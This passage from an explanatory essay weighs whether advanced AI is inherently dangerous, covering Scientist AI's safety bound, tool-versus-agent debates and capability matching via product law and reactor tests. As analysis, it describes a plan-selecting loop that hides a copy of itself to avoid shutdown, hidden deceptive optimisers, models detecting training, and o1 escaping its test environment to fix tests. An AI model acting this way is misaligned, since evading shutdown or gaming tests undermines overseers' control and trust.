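| $K = 100$ and $e^{100}$ harmful patterns | 0.2% |
| $K$ of about 206 or more, one pattern | no limit below 100% |

Bengio's team argues that $K$ should be small because consequence-invariant training receives no signal about which predictors are dangerous, but nobody has measured $K$. They expect it to be at most a constant multiple of $m_H$, but don't say what the constant is. In this example $m_H$ is 100, so a constant just above 2 would make the bound useless. They expect the logarithm of the number of harmful patterns to grow in the same way.

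They also expect the real case to be much more favourable, because $d_B$ is roughly the number of questions a predictor can answer, which is astronomically large. Whether this helps depends on how the threshold $v_{\text{bad}}$ changes as $d_B$ grows. With a million dimensions and $v_{\text{bad}}$ still at 5%, the exponent would be about −131,000, and $K$ would have to be enormous to matter. But if a predictor makes the same average error on each question, its total error grows with the number of questions, and 100 errors of a given size make up a smaller share of that total. If danger requires five times the average share, as in the original example, the exponent stays near −202 however large $d_B$ becomes, on the same scale as the $K$ that the team expects.

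The assumption that the arrows are spread evenly is another weak point. Training penalises some kinds of error much less than others. If it hardly penalises the errors that could lead to harm, dangerous predictors could be far more common than the formula implies. The team acknowledges that the exponent could collapse in that case.

### What the proof leaves out

The theorem concerns one risk, that the Predictor itself turns out to be misaligned. Bengio's team excludes four other sources of harm:

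- People may misuse an honest Predictor. The guardrail might catch a question about a toxin, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.
- The Predictor may make honest mistakes because it has too little data or computing power.
- Someone may build an agent on top of the Predictor.
- Several Predictors may interact, and the team leaves open whether they would remain safe together.

The exclusion of honest mistakes matters because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimates. If the dataset contains nothing about a new hazard, the posterior may give it a low probability. A Predictor that gives a similar estimate will then count as safe, even if its answers lead to a disaster.

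The guardrail checks one step at a time, like the filter that lets through thousands of small bank transfers. It may release a thousand answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by only 0.01. If these increases added together, the log-odds would rise by 10, making the odds of harm about 22,000 times higher. The theorem limits the risk from a whole series of answers, but someone must first show that the guardrail would keep that risk acceptable even with the ideal posterior. The team suggests giving the system a total risk budget, with each release using part of it.

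### Hidden optimisers

A network might predict well by making plans internally, and those plans might serve a goal that nobody rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues drew attention to this possibility in 2019. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that training a system hard on one objective doesn't make it adopt that objective. For example, natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, yet people invented contraception.

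Bengio's team replies that a hidden optimiser is dangerous only if it makes a long series of coordinated errors about safety. Either its planning would appear in the Explainer's statements, where auditors could find it, or the errors would worsen its training score and form one of the rare patterns that the bound covers.

This reply depends on whether training favours such networks, which is the point in dispute. Hardly any random network can write English, but training reliably finds networks that can, because writing English improves the score. If internal planning also improves the score, training may find planners too. The theorem partly allows for this by comparing only networks with similar scores. But planners may still be much more common among trained networks than among random ones with the same score, and if planners are more often dangerous, $K$ will be large.

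To test this, the team suggests training predictors from many random starting points, grouping them by score and searching each group for dangerous ones. Researchers could also check whether information available during training, such as the size of the network's remaining errors, helps identify the dangerous ones. If it did, that would be a sign of a large $K$. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it, since a search can miss a dangerous network that behaves well when tested.

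### Predictions that fulfil themselves

Even a Predictor with no goals can change the world by publishing a forecast. Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of failing if the Predictor publishes a failure forecast of 50% or more, because depositors will panic, and a 5% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 90% and 5% would then both be accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish.

Bengio's team has the Predictor estimate what would happen if the system published a given forecast $q$. A consistent forecast is one that remains correct after people react to it:

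$$q = Q(y \mid x, \operatorname{do}(\text{publish } q)).$$

The "do" notation means that the system sets the published forecast from outside, so publishing it is not evidence about the past. If several forecasts are consistent, the scaffold selects one by an explicit rule, such as picking the one least likely to lead to harm. If none is consistent, it can select the one that comes closest to consistency.

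This moves the choice from the Predictor to code that people can read, which is an improvement, but the choice still has consequences. Publishing the 5% forecast is clearly better for the bank's depositors. If two forecasts about an election were both self-fulfilling, however, whoever wrote the rule would be choosing the winner.

### Knowledge that the system doesn't report

In 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a system to report what it has worked out internally. Their main example is a system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and make the cameras show it still in place. The system may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but if it has learned to answer as a person watching the screen would, it will report that the diamond is safe.

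Scientist AI distinguishes the statement "the diamond is there" from "a viewer would say that the diamond is there", so a user can ask about the first directly. The Explainer must also give its reasons in ordinary language, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. Bengio's team admits that these measures solve only part of the problem, because a network may contain information that it can't express in words. They say the safety bound doesn't require a full solution, since hidden knowledge is dangerous only when it leads to coordinated errors. The answer to this objection therefore also depends on how small $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $K$ are.

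### Whether the posterior is a safe target

Some criticism concerns the ideal the Predictor is supposed to approach. In 2016 Christiano argued that a prior favouring short programs could give weight to strange explanations of the data. In these, intelligent beings elsewhere make correct predictions for a long time so that, at an important moment, they can mislead whoever relies on the predictions.

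Bengio's team replies that a posterior can include models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent. They think questioning the Explainer would reveal an explanation involving such agents if it became dominant. The posterior would also assign a high probability to the harm those agents cause, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

The point about caution is doubtful because an explanation involving a deceiver might predict reassuring answers and no harm. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so it offers no protection if those estimates are misleading. The team's assumptions include a neutral prior and neutral data.

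*AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable to the design. It calls Scientist AI an important approach to making a model safe by design, but proposes combining it with independent verification and with operational controls across the whole system.

### How far LawZero has got

Scientist AI is a proposed design with a conditional safety proof. People who think all advanced AI is dangerous can accept the proof and still doubt that any highly capable system would meet its conditions.

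LawZero described the result in July 2026 as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. In the same announcement, it claimed that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", which goes further than the theorem. The theorem limits danger at each stage of training, but the argument for accuracy depends on a sufficient but unspecified amount of data and computing power. A guardrail that withholds answers will also sometimes refuse users who have a legitimate reason to ask.

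No prototype or test of the Predictor was publicly known by late November 2026. The only experiment LawZero listed among its research at that time used existing open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, by switching parts of it off or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence it was. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy.

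The researchers considered whether models could use such clues to recognise that they are in training, since developers have used the switching-off technique, called *dropout*, during training. A model that could do this might behave differently after training. The experiment is relevant to AI safety, but it doesn't test Scientist AI. LawZero's list omits the July safety paper, so it may also omit work on a prototype.

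According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the Canadian and German funding will help LawZero expand its research team, open an office in Berlin and secure its own computing infrastructure in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first would be a guardrail that monitors other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and blocks actions that seem too likely to cause harm. The Predictor would then be part of a larger system that acts, and the theorem doesn't cover that larger system.

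## Whether a non-agentic part stays safe inside a system that acts

The safety proof for Scientist AI covers only one component, the Predictor, but people will always use the Predictor as part of a larger system. That system includes the program that sends questions to the Predictor and the people or machines that act on its answers, and it can be dangerous even if the Predictor is safe.

### A predictor and ten lines of code

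Suppose a company has an accurate predictor with no goals, and a list of 1,000 plans. The company wants its profit to rise by 10% this year. For each plan $a$, a program asks the predictor how likely this is if the company carries out the plan, and it keeps the plan with the highest answer:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; Q(\text{profit rises by 10\%} \mid \operatorname{do}(a)).$$

The program then carries out that plan by sending emails, placing orders and moving money. A programmer could write this loop in about ten lines.

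The predictor hasn't changed. It gives the same probabilities it would give a curious economist, and nobody has trained it on the results. But the whole system is now agentic in the strict sense, because it selects actions for their expected effects in order to reach a goal, which is contained in the question the loop sends to the predictor.

Instrumental convergence can appear in the same way. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of working if the program runs all year, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the program off and ruin the plan. The predictor correctly estimates the plan's chance of success at 72%. A second plan is identical except that it first hides a copy of the program on a rented server, which cuts the chance of a shutdown to 1%. The predictor correctly estimates this plan's chance at 79%, so the loop carries it out. The system now resists being switched off, although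 no part of it prefers to stay on.

Picking the plan most likely to succeed can also make a rare danger common. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 plans would do serious harm, for example by deceiving a regulator. A manager who picked at random would choose a harmful plan 1% of the time. But breaking rules sometimes works where nothing else does, so suppose ordinary plans have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 90%, and harmful plans between 0 and 100%. The probability that at least one harmful plan scores above 90%, higher than any ordinary plan, is then $1 - 0.9^{10}$. The loop therefore carries out a harmful plan about 65% of the time, even though every answer from the predictor is correct.

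### Karnofsky's Tool AI

People have argued about this since at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He pointed to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to choose another. He called this kind of software a "tool". It calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then explains the result to the user, whereas an agent does the same calculation and then executes the action.

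By this definition, the company's program would become a tool if its last line displayed the winning plan instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software. He considered it a category error to say that a tool "wants" anything, so he saw no reason to expect one to deceive its users. He expected a general AI in tool mode to be extremely useful and much safer than one in agent mode.

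He answered three objections. Some people expected advanced AI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought such a program would inevitably produce an agent. He doubted both points, and suggested that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of self-improvement and become a better tool. Others had told him that a tool would need to act to collect data. He replied that it could treat its existing data as fixed and, if more data would help, explain what to collect and how. The last objection was that someone would build an agent anyway to gain power. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore any theory of how to build a safe agent, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

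That is a good reply to the Singularity Institute, which was working on such a theory. But it means the safety of the whole system depends on whatever stops people from changing the last line of the program, and the tool itself can't stop them.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He mainly objected that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a safe program.

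A program can't check every possible plan for a hard problem, so it needs some way to find promising ones. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check a solution by turning the cube, but by his account people took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A machine that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code, not just look up routes.

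The company's list of 1,000 plans makes this difficulty easy to miss. If people write the list, they can cross out anything alarming, but the system will never find a plan they didn't think of. If a machine writes it, someone has to show that this machine is safe too.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a tool could explain its advice. The chess computer Deep Blue could have justified a move only with a search tree of billions of positions. A more advanced system might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could verify the claim by reading the sequence. Designers could try to fix this by scoring plans partly on how well the user understands them, but the program would then be selecting explanations for their effect on the user. A false explanation that leads to a good outcome can score higher than a true one if the score rewards good outcomes, and the program might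 persuade the user to take drugs if it rewards happiness.

The problem with explanations is serious for a tool that optimises what it tells people, but much less so for a predictor whose training never rewards an answer for its effects, the kind Bengio's team proposes. Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't made much progress on saying precisely how much safety human approval adds.

His argument was stronger when he disputed that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's input. In his view, programmers usually leave humans out because getting their advice is too burdensome or adds too little.

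### Plans that call the planner

So far, a person has written the loop, and a careful company could tell its programmers not to write one. But the tool itself might suggest the loop. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a tool that looks for the best use of its owner's resources may find that it is the most valuable of them, and the best plan may then be to put it to work directly.

Such a plan would score well because it can recover from failed steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working, and fails if any step fails. It succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If a script instead queries the predictor for advice whenever a step fails, then tries once more with the same 90% chance, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan succeeds about 90% of the time. An accurate predictor would therefore rate the script higher, and a user who followed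 its advice and ran the script would have started an agent.

A familiar thought experiment in AI safety considers a language model that only completes text. A user asks how to achieve something ambitious, and the model replies with a short program that repeatedly calls the model and runs whatever code it returns. The model could write this without wanting power, since such a program may be a good answer. The resulting agent needn't share the model's goals, if the model has any. On this view, the underlying danger is a powerful search for plans that work, and agents are among the things it will find.

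The argument applies to systems that invent plans. A predictor that only estimates the probability of statements written by others can't propose the script, but it would score the script highly if someone else put it on the list. In Scientist AI, the Explainer proposes the statements, so it needs at least as much scrutiny here as the Predictor.

### Gwern's two claims

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people will prefer agents to tools and that agents will be more intelligent. If only the first claim is true, a tool could still answer questions as well as an agent, but if agents also learn and reason better, tools will fall behind even at answering questions.

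Gwern bases the claim about preference partly on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only one part of it gets faster. If a human check takes half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. Humans may also start to make the results worse. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that by around 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

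The claim about intelligence depends on the advantage of choosing what to learn from. Suppose a learner has to find a cutoff between 0 and 1, and each example is a number labeled as above or below the cutoff. With random numbers, the learner needs about 2,000 examples to narrow the cutoff to a range of one thousandth, but if it can always ask about the middle of the remaining range, it needs only ten, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Gwern describes similar gains when neural networks choose which part of an input to examine, how long to compute or which examples to train on. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

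Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always work as a tool by not acting, and it can do better wherever acting helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that agents can be harder to build and need more computing power to train.

The claim about preference seems well supported, but the claim about intelligence depends on a very broad sense of "action". A learner that asks about the middle of a range and a network that looks twice at part of a picture are both improving their own knowledge, and neither needs a goal in the outside world. These examples show that passive learning is wasteful, but not that high capability requires a system that tries to change the world. Gwern's case is stronger for questions that only a physical experiment can answer. The proof also compares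 tools with the best possible agent, and a tool could be worse than that agent while far surpassing humans.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims instead that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, so the incident is evidence about current methods, but it doesn't show whether a capable predictor trained in another way would develop the same tendency.

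### Putting the agency in readable code

In an appendix to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio's team considers the objection that a competitive system must run experiments, gather information and use tools. They reply that the system can do all this while the Predictor remains non-agentic, because the scaffold or a human can take the actions. The system's goals would then be in code that auditors can read, instead of hidden in a neural network's weights.

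They attach conditions to the use of tools such as databases and simulations. The system may use a tool only to answer the current question more accurately, and the Predictor may use the results only as information to reason from. If a trained component chooses which tools to call, developers must define its success as a better training score for the Predictor, never as an effect on the world. These conditions would allow much of what Gwern describes, including the learner that queries the middle of a range, but not a component that learns to make money.

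The team also says that the Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder for a flawed Predictor to follow a long-term strategy. This protection is weaker inside a larger system, which can store notes and include them in the next question.

Readable code is a good defence against hidden goals, but a weaker one against a stated goal that leads to harm. Anyone who reads the company's loop can see that it maximises the chance of higher profit, but they can't tell from the code which plan it will choose. The scaffold therefore also needs its guardrail to remove the risky plans.

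Suppose a guardrail catches 99% of harmful plans and its misses are independent. If the loop searches 1,000 plans, the guardrail cuts the chance that it carries out a harmful one from 65% to about 1%. But if the loop searches 100,000 plans with the same proportion of harmful ones, the guardrail will miss about one on average, and the chance rises back to about 65%. A guardrail that is good enough for a limited search can therefore fail when the search becomes more powerful. Theory also limits what any filter outside a model can guarantee.

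Bengio's team concedes that their argument does not cover a Predictor trained on live feedback about the effects of its own use. Such training would bring back the selection pressure that the design is meant to remove. For instance, the company might try several versions of its predictor for a month each and keep the one whose plans earned the most. A version that underestimated the harm from profitable plans would get more of them past the guardrail and earn more, so the company would tend to keep it. Selection would then favour the kind of coordinated error that must be rare for the safety bound to hold.

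The company would have a reason to do this, since Gwern thinks agents are better partly because they learn from the results of their own actions. How much a disinterested predictor would lose depends on whether most of the agents' advantage comes from choosing what to learn, which the team's rules allow, or from being rewarded for results in the world, which they don't. To find out, researchers would need a working Predictor to compare with agents of similar size.

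Even if developers follow all these rules, the proof doesn't cover an agent built on top of the Predictor, and the team doesn't try to design one.

### Google DeepMind's view

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also consider it theoretically possible to separate high cognitive ability from agency. They write that AI "may not strictly require an agentic formulation to achieve superhuman performance". Besides oracles and Scientist AI, they mention "myopic" systems, which optimise only for immediate rewards or over short periods and so might avoid some of the usual reasons to gather resources or resist shutdown.

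They expect developers to build agents anyway. Human feedback is slow and expensive, so there is pressure to give AI systems more autonomy, and they think the most influential systems will probably be fully autonomous. They warn that an agent that gets fewer corrections relies more on its internal objectives, which makes it more likely to pursue instrumental goals in unintended ways. Their position therefore supports Gwern's claim about preference but not the idea that capability requires agency. Their position is a judgement, and they say they have discussed non-agentic AI only very superficially.

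Genewein and colleagues also argue that a question-answering model in a persistent world is already an agent, whose actions are the texts it produces. If its goal is to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to manipulate users into asking easier questions. This is a broader sense of "agent" than the strict one. Consequence-invariance is meant to prevent training from creating the incentive they describe, but it can't prevent a user from adding a loop after training that selects plans for their effects.

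### What a non-agentic counterexample has to specify

A predictor that only answers a careful person's questions is a possible AI system. If it is above level $c$ and safe when used this way, it is a counterexample to the every-AI claim, whatever someone else might do with a copy. But showing that people can have the benefits of advanced AI without the risk requires describing the system they would actually use.

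Let $U$ be the set of permitted uses, and let $u(Q)$ be the system that results from using the predictor $Q$ in way $u$. The safety claim is then

$$\forall u \in U\;\; \neg R(u(Q)),$$

together with a reason to expect that nobody will use $Q$ in any other way.

A description of $Q$ must say how its developers will update it, because an update based on live results could turn it into a different kind of system. "Answering questions" is too vague a description of $U$, because the company's loop only asks the predictor questions. The description of $U$ should state whether a program may act on an answer without human approval, how many plans it may compare, and what the guardrail must block. For LawZero's planned guardrail, the description would have to include the AI systems it monitors, since they would be the parts that act.

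Keeping people within the permitted uses is more a matter of security than of AI design. A developer could keep the predictor on its own servers, check who is using it and refuse to connect it to software that acts. This may not be enough if the predictor's answers help other people's agents. *llms as a planning overhang* warns that language models used as tools could be an accelerant when agentic AI arrives, even if they don't threaten human survival themselves. If the developer publishes the predictor for anyone to download, $U$ has to include every loop that anyone might write around it.

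## Whether the safe design must match the capabilities of the risky one

A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more accurately than any human, and nobody fears losing control of it. But this is no reason to doubt that advanced AI is inherently dangerous, because that claim is about machines that can do far more than arithmetic.

Almost any system can be made safe by weakening it. If engineers damaged a dangerous AI system until it could barely finish a sentence, it would be safe, but this would show only that weak systems are safe, which both sides already believed. A counterexample therefore needs a *capability match*, meaning that it can do the tasks, or reach the level of ability, at which the risk supposedly begins. Chess programs don't meet this condition for a claim about general AI.

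### How much the safe design has to do

It is easy to make the condition too strict by requiring the safe design to equal the best unsafe system. The every-AI claim doesn't call for that. Let $\text{cap}(x)$ be the capability of system $x$ on some scale, and let a system at exactly $c$ count as above level $c$. The claim is then

$$\forall x\,(\text{cap}(x) \geq c \rightarrow R(x)),$$

and a system $d$ refutes it if $\text{cap}(d) \geq c$ and $\neg R(d)$. The best unsafe system doesn't appear in either formula.

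Suppose the claim is that every system with a capability of at least $c = 100$ is dangerous. A safe system at 100 would refute it, even if an unsafe rival had a capability of 150, but a safe system at 90 would not, because the claim doesn't cover systems below 100. The unsafe rival may win every customer, which affects whether anyone will build the safe system, but the claim would still be false.

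A safe system at level $s$ refutes every version of the claim with $c \leq s$ and no version with $c > s$. So if a system at level 100 is safe, a believer can still raise $c$ from 100 to 101, or to 150. But if danger is certain only from 150, the claim gives no reason to fear a system at 120, and anyone who wants to ban systems at that level needs a different argument, for example that most of them are dangerous.

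People who want to use a safe design in place of a risky one need it to do the jobs they want done. If curing most diseases takes a system at capability level 85, a safe system at 90 would provide the cures, and people might then see no reason to build anything at 100, even though the safe system would be irrelevant to the claim about 100. A safe system at 100 would refute that claim but would still be inadequate for someone whose job takes a system at 130.

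### Unstated levels and several kinds of capability

Hardly anyone specifies $c$. Writers refer to "advanced" or "superhuman" AI, and even the usual definition of superintelligence leaves open how far a system must exceed humans or at how many tasks.

Some definitions of superintelligence also include dangerous abilities. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The Act's criteria for superintelligence include a system's ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Such criteria may suit a ban, which is meant to catch dangerous systems, but they would be a poor basis for a claim about inherent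 risk. If a system had to meet all of them, "every superintelligence can resist shutdown" would be true by definition, because a machine that people could always switch off would not count as a superintelligence, however clever it was.

Another difficulty is that capability isn't a single number. Here are invented scores for two systems on three kinds of work:

| System | Predicting experiments | Writing software | Running long projects alone |
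|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agent | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Safe predictor | 140 | 105 | 20 |

The predictor's average score is 88, below a threshold of 100. If predicting experiments counts double, its average rises to 101. The predictor is the same in both cases, so an average can't show whether it matches the risky design's capabilities.

Whether the safe design must match a capability depends on whether the argument for danger relies on it. The predictor beats the agent at predicting experiments, so it is a serious counterexample to the claim that high intelligence is dangerous in itself, but it is irrelevant to the claim that the danger comes from running long projects without supervision. Scientist AI, for instance, could match dangerous systems in scientific understanding but would be designed to be less capable of independent action.

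### The same question in product law

Courts face a similar problem when someone hurt by a product argues that the manufacturer should have made it differently. American judges often consult the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Comment k to section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts, from 1965, deals with "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody can make safe for their ordinary use "in the present state of human knowledge". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious injury but protected people from a disease that is almost always fatal. A seller who prepares such a product properly and gives adequate warnings isn't liable merely because it is dangerous.

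The words about present knowledge mattered because manufacturers later grew the virus in cell cultures instead of animal nerve tissue, and the new vaccines were much safer. A doctor in 1965 could not avoid the danger, but it was never inherent in rabies vaccines. The claim that nobody can build a safe advanced AI could likewise be true only for now.

Other products are harder to make safer without turning them into something else. A Texas statute limits liability for common products that consumers know to be inherently unsafe. CLM's *Texas Product Liability Resources* lists the statute's examples as sugar, castor oil, alcohol, tobacco, butter and oysters. Alcohol-free whisky would be safer than whisky, but most people who order whisky want the alcohol.

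Under Section 2(b) of the 1998 Third Restatement on product liability, a product's design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and if leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. An injured person therefore usually has to produce something like a counterexample. Henderson and Twerski, the two professors who drafted the rule, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the majority position in American courts. They require an alternative in most but not all design cases. The rule had bitter opponents. The law firm Bradley (2014) quotes one who thought it "contravenes the foundational policies of products liability law".

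Whether a safer alternative exists can depend on how broadly a court defines the product. The Restatement's commentary discusses toy guns that fire hard pellets. A water pistol is a safer alternative if the court considers toy guns in general. But if buyers care so much about realism that the court considers only guns that fire hard pellets, there is no safer alternative.

*Caterpillar v. Shears*, a 1995 Texas Supreme Court case, shows this in practice. Cipriano Shears was moving sodium sulphate in a warehouse with a front-end loader, a nine-ton machine with a bucket on a hydraulic arm. Dust had cut visibility to a few feet, and another loader hit his from behind. His employer had removed the 700-pound steel frame that protects the driver because the loader also had to work between the decks of ships, where the frame wouldn't fit. Both sides agreed that the frame would have prevented his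 injuries. A jury awarded him and his family $5.85 million in compensation.

Shears's expert argued that no loader should have a removable frame, and Shears showed the court other manufacturers' loaders with permanent frames. The court ruled against him. Justice Gonzalez wrote that Shears had offered no safer design that "could perform the same tasks" as the Caterpillar loader, including working in low spaces. Adding two wheels and a cab to a motorcycle would make it safer, Gonzalez wrote, "but then it is no longer a motorcycle". The expert had suggested separate machines for separate jobs but had not explained how customers would pay for them.

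The court required the alternative design to serve every purpose the loader was built for. But the accident happened in a warehouse, where a loader with a permanent frame might have moved the sulphate just as well. If the court had compared designs for that job only, the other manufacturers' machines would have been much stronger evidence. People who argue about AI can reach opposite conclusions for the same reason, if one compares how well systems answer scientific questions and the other compares them on everything an agent can do.

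Failing the test doesn't make a product safe, either. The loader without its frame was as dangerous after the ruling as before. The existence of a safer design also isn't enough to make a manufacturer liable in Texas. In a case the court heard in 2014, Chief Justice Hecht wrote that the product's risks must also outweigh its usefulness.

In court, the injured person presents a safe design to prove that the manufacturer could have avoided the harm. In the dispute over AI, people more often present one in AI's defence. If Scientist AI could do the work that companies now give to agents, it would support both arguments, because the danger would not be inherent in AI that does such work, and companies that kept using dangerous agents would have lost an excuse.

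### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed applying much the same test to AI. Their *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in the US Senate on 29 September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal law. Anyone claiming that a defective design made an AI system unreasonably dangerous would have to prove that the developer could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks with a reasonable alternative design. The bill's definition of "design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer couldn't escape liability just because nobody had planned the behaviour. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors treat the risk as operational, in the terms used here, blaming companies for rushing products to market and maintaining that innovation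 and safety can go together.

Suppose a business sued the developer of an AI agent that had broken into its network, and the business offered Scientist AI as the alternative design. The developer could reply, on the reasoning in *Shears*, that Scientist AI is a different product because a predictor can't carry out a long programming job. The business would do better to propose the same agent with stricter isolation, which could still do the job.

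The bill makes an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, for which nobody would have to prove that an alternative exists. The exception allows that a product may be too dangerous to sell even if no safer version can replace it, which is roughly what many pessimists think about superintelligence. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 has the same exception, according to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A pending New Jersey bill also doesn't require an alternative design, but it takes a different approach. It would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

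The AI LEAD Act has made little progress. In late August 2026, PRIA's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as "Introduced", with no roll-call votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

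### Reactors that cool themselves

Nuclear engineers have built a safe design to answer a similar claim, that every reactor needs powered cooling to prevent a meltdown, and have tested it at increasing scale. A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, because the products of fission continue to decay. In most power reactors, pumps have to carry this heat away. The 2011 accident at Fukushima seemed to support the claim, because three reactors melted down after a tsunami cut off the power for cooling.

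Engineers had evidence against this long before Fukushima. On 3 April 1986 they tested EBR-II, a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho that produced about 60 megawatts of heat. With the reactor at full power and its automatic shutdown disabled, they cut off the pumps that pushed coolant through the core. In a second test, they stopped the system that carried heat away from the reactor. Both times the reactor's materials expanded as they warmed, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died down. Planchon, Golden and colleagues report in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* that natural processes shut the reactor down without damaging the core. According to Argonne National Laboratory, which ran the reactor, the temperature settled near its normal level within ten minutes.

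A sceptic could reply that EBR-II was too small. A large commercial reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, fifty times as much as EBR-II did. If the claim was about commercial reactors, EBR-II didn't reach the threshold. Neither did the AVR, an experimental German reactor that also passed a test with its power off, according to New Atlas.

The next test, at the HTR-PM plant in Shandong, China, came closer. The plant has two gas-cooled reactors whose fuel is packed into heat-resistant balls. In mid-2023, researchers from Tsinghua University cut the power to the cooling systems while each reactor was producing 200 megawatts of heat. The reactors cooled down without intervention, and conditions stabilised after about 35 hours. The plant entered commercial operation that December. The American Nuclear Society's *Chinese pebble-bed reactor passes "meltdown" test* quotes the researchers'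 conclusion, published in 2024, that the tests showed "the existence of commercial-scale inherent safety for the first time". Tsinghua is also the project's technical leader, so a test by outsiders would be useful confirmation.

If the results are right, they refute the claim that every commercial reactor needs powered cooling to prevent a meltdown. They don't show that a single reactor of 3,000 megawatts could do without it. Power Magazine gives the power density of HTR-PM as about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, roughly one-thirtieth of that of a commercial pressurised water reactor, the most common type. This low density lets heat leave the core without powered cooling. But at that density, a core of 3,000 megawatts would fill about 940 cubic metres, compared with about 31 for a pressurised water reactor, and heat from its centre would have much further to travel. A utility could get the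 same output from fifteen separate reactors of 200 megawatts, which might suit an electricity grid. The design would still not suit a submarine, which needs a compact reactor, because the low power density that helps make it safe also makes it bulky.

Passive cooling also deals with only some of the ways a reactor can cause harm. GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, points out that HTR-PM has inherently safe characteristics but is not an inherently safe reactor.

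The tests did not make reactors already in operation any safer. Pressurised water reactors still need active steps to shut them down in an emergency and powered pumps to circulate coolant, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Their owners can't turn them into HTR-PMs, which have a different fuel, coolant and core. In thinc.blog's *First Fool-Proof Nuke?* (2024), Zhe Dong, one of the Tsinghua researchers, says that every other commercial reactor up to then had an emergency core cooling system. The success in Idaho did not protect Chernobyl, where disaster struck three weeks later, according to the US Department of Energy. Likewise, a working Scientist AI would not make the agents that companies already run any safer.

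### Plans that only an unsafe system could find

Some critics of the capability condition are pessimists who think that a safe system could never fully match an unsafe one, even with unlimited time, money and computing power. They argue that an unsafe system can consider every plan, including those that deceive people or ignore their orders, while a safe system has to leave some out, and that removing a restriction never makes the best available plan worse and sometimes makes it better.

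This may well be true, but the threshold form of the condition doesn't require the safe system to fully match the risky one. Suppose the best plan for some project has a 95% chance of working but involves lying to a regulator, and the best honest plan has a 90% chance. A safe system that uses the honest plan still meets a threshold of 80%.

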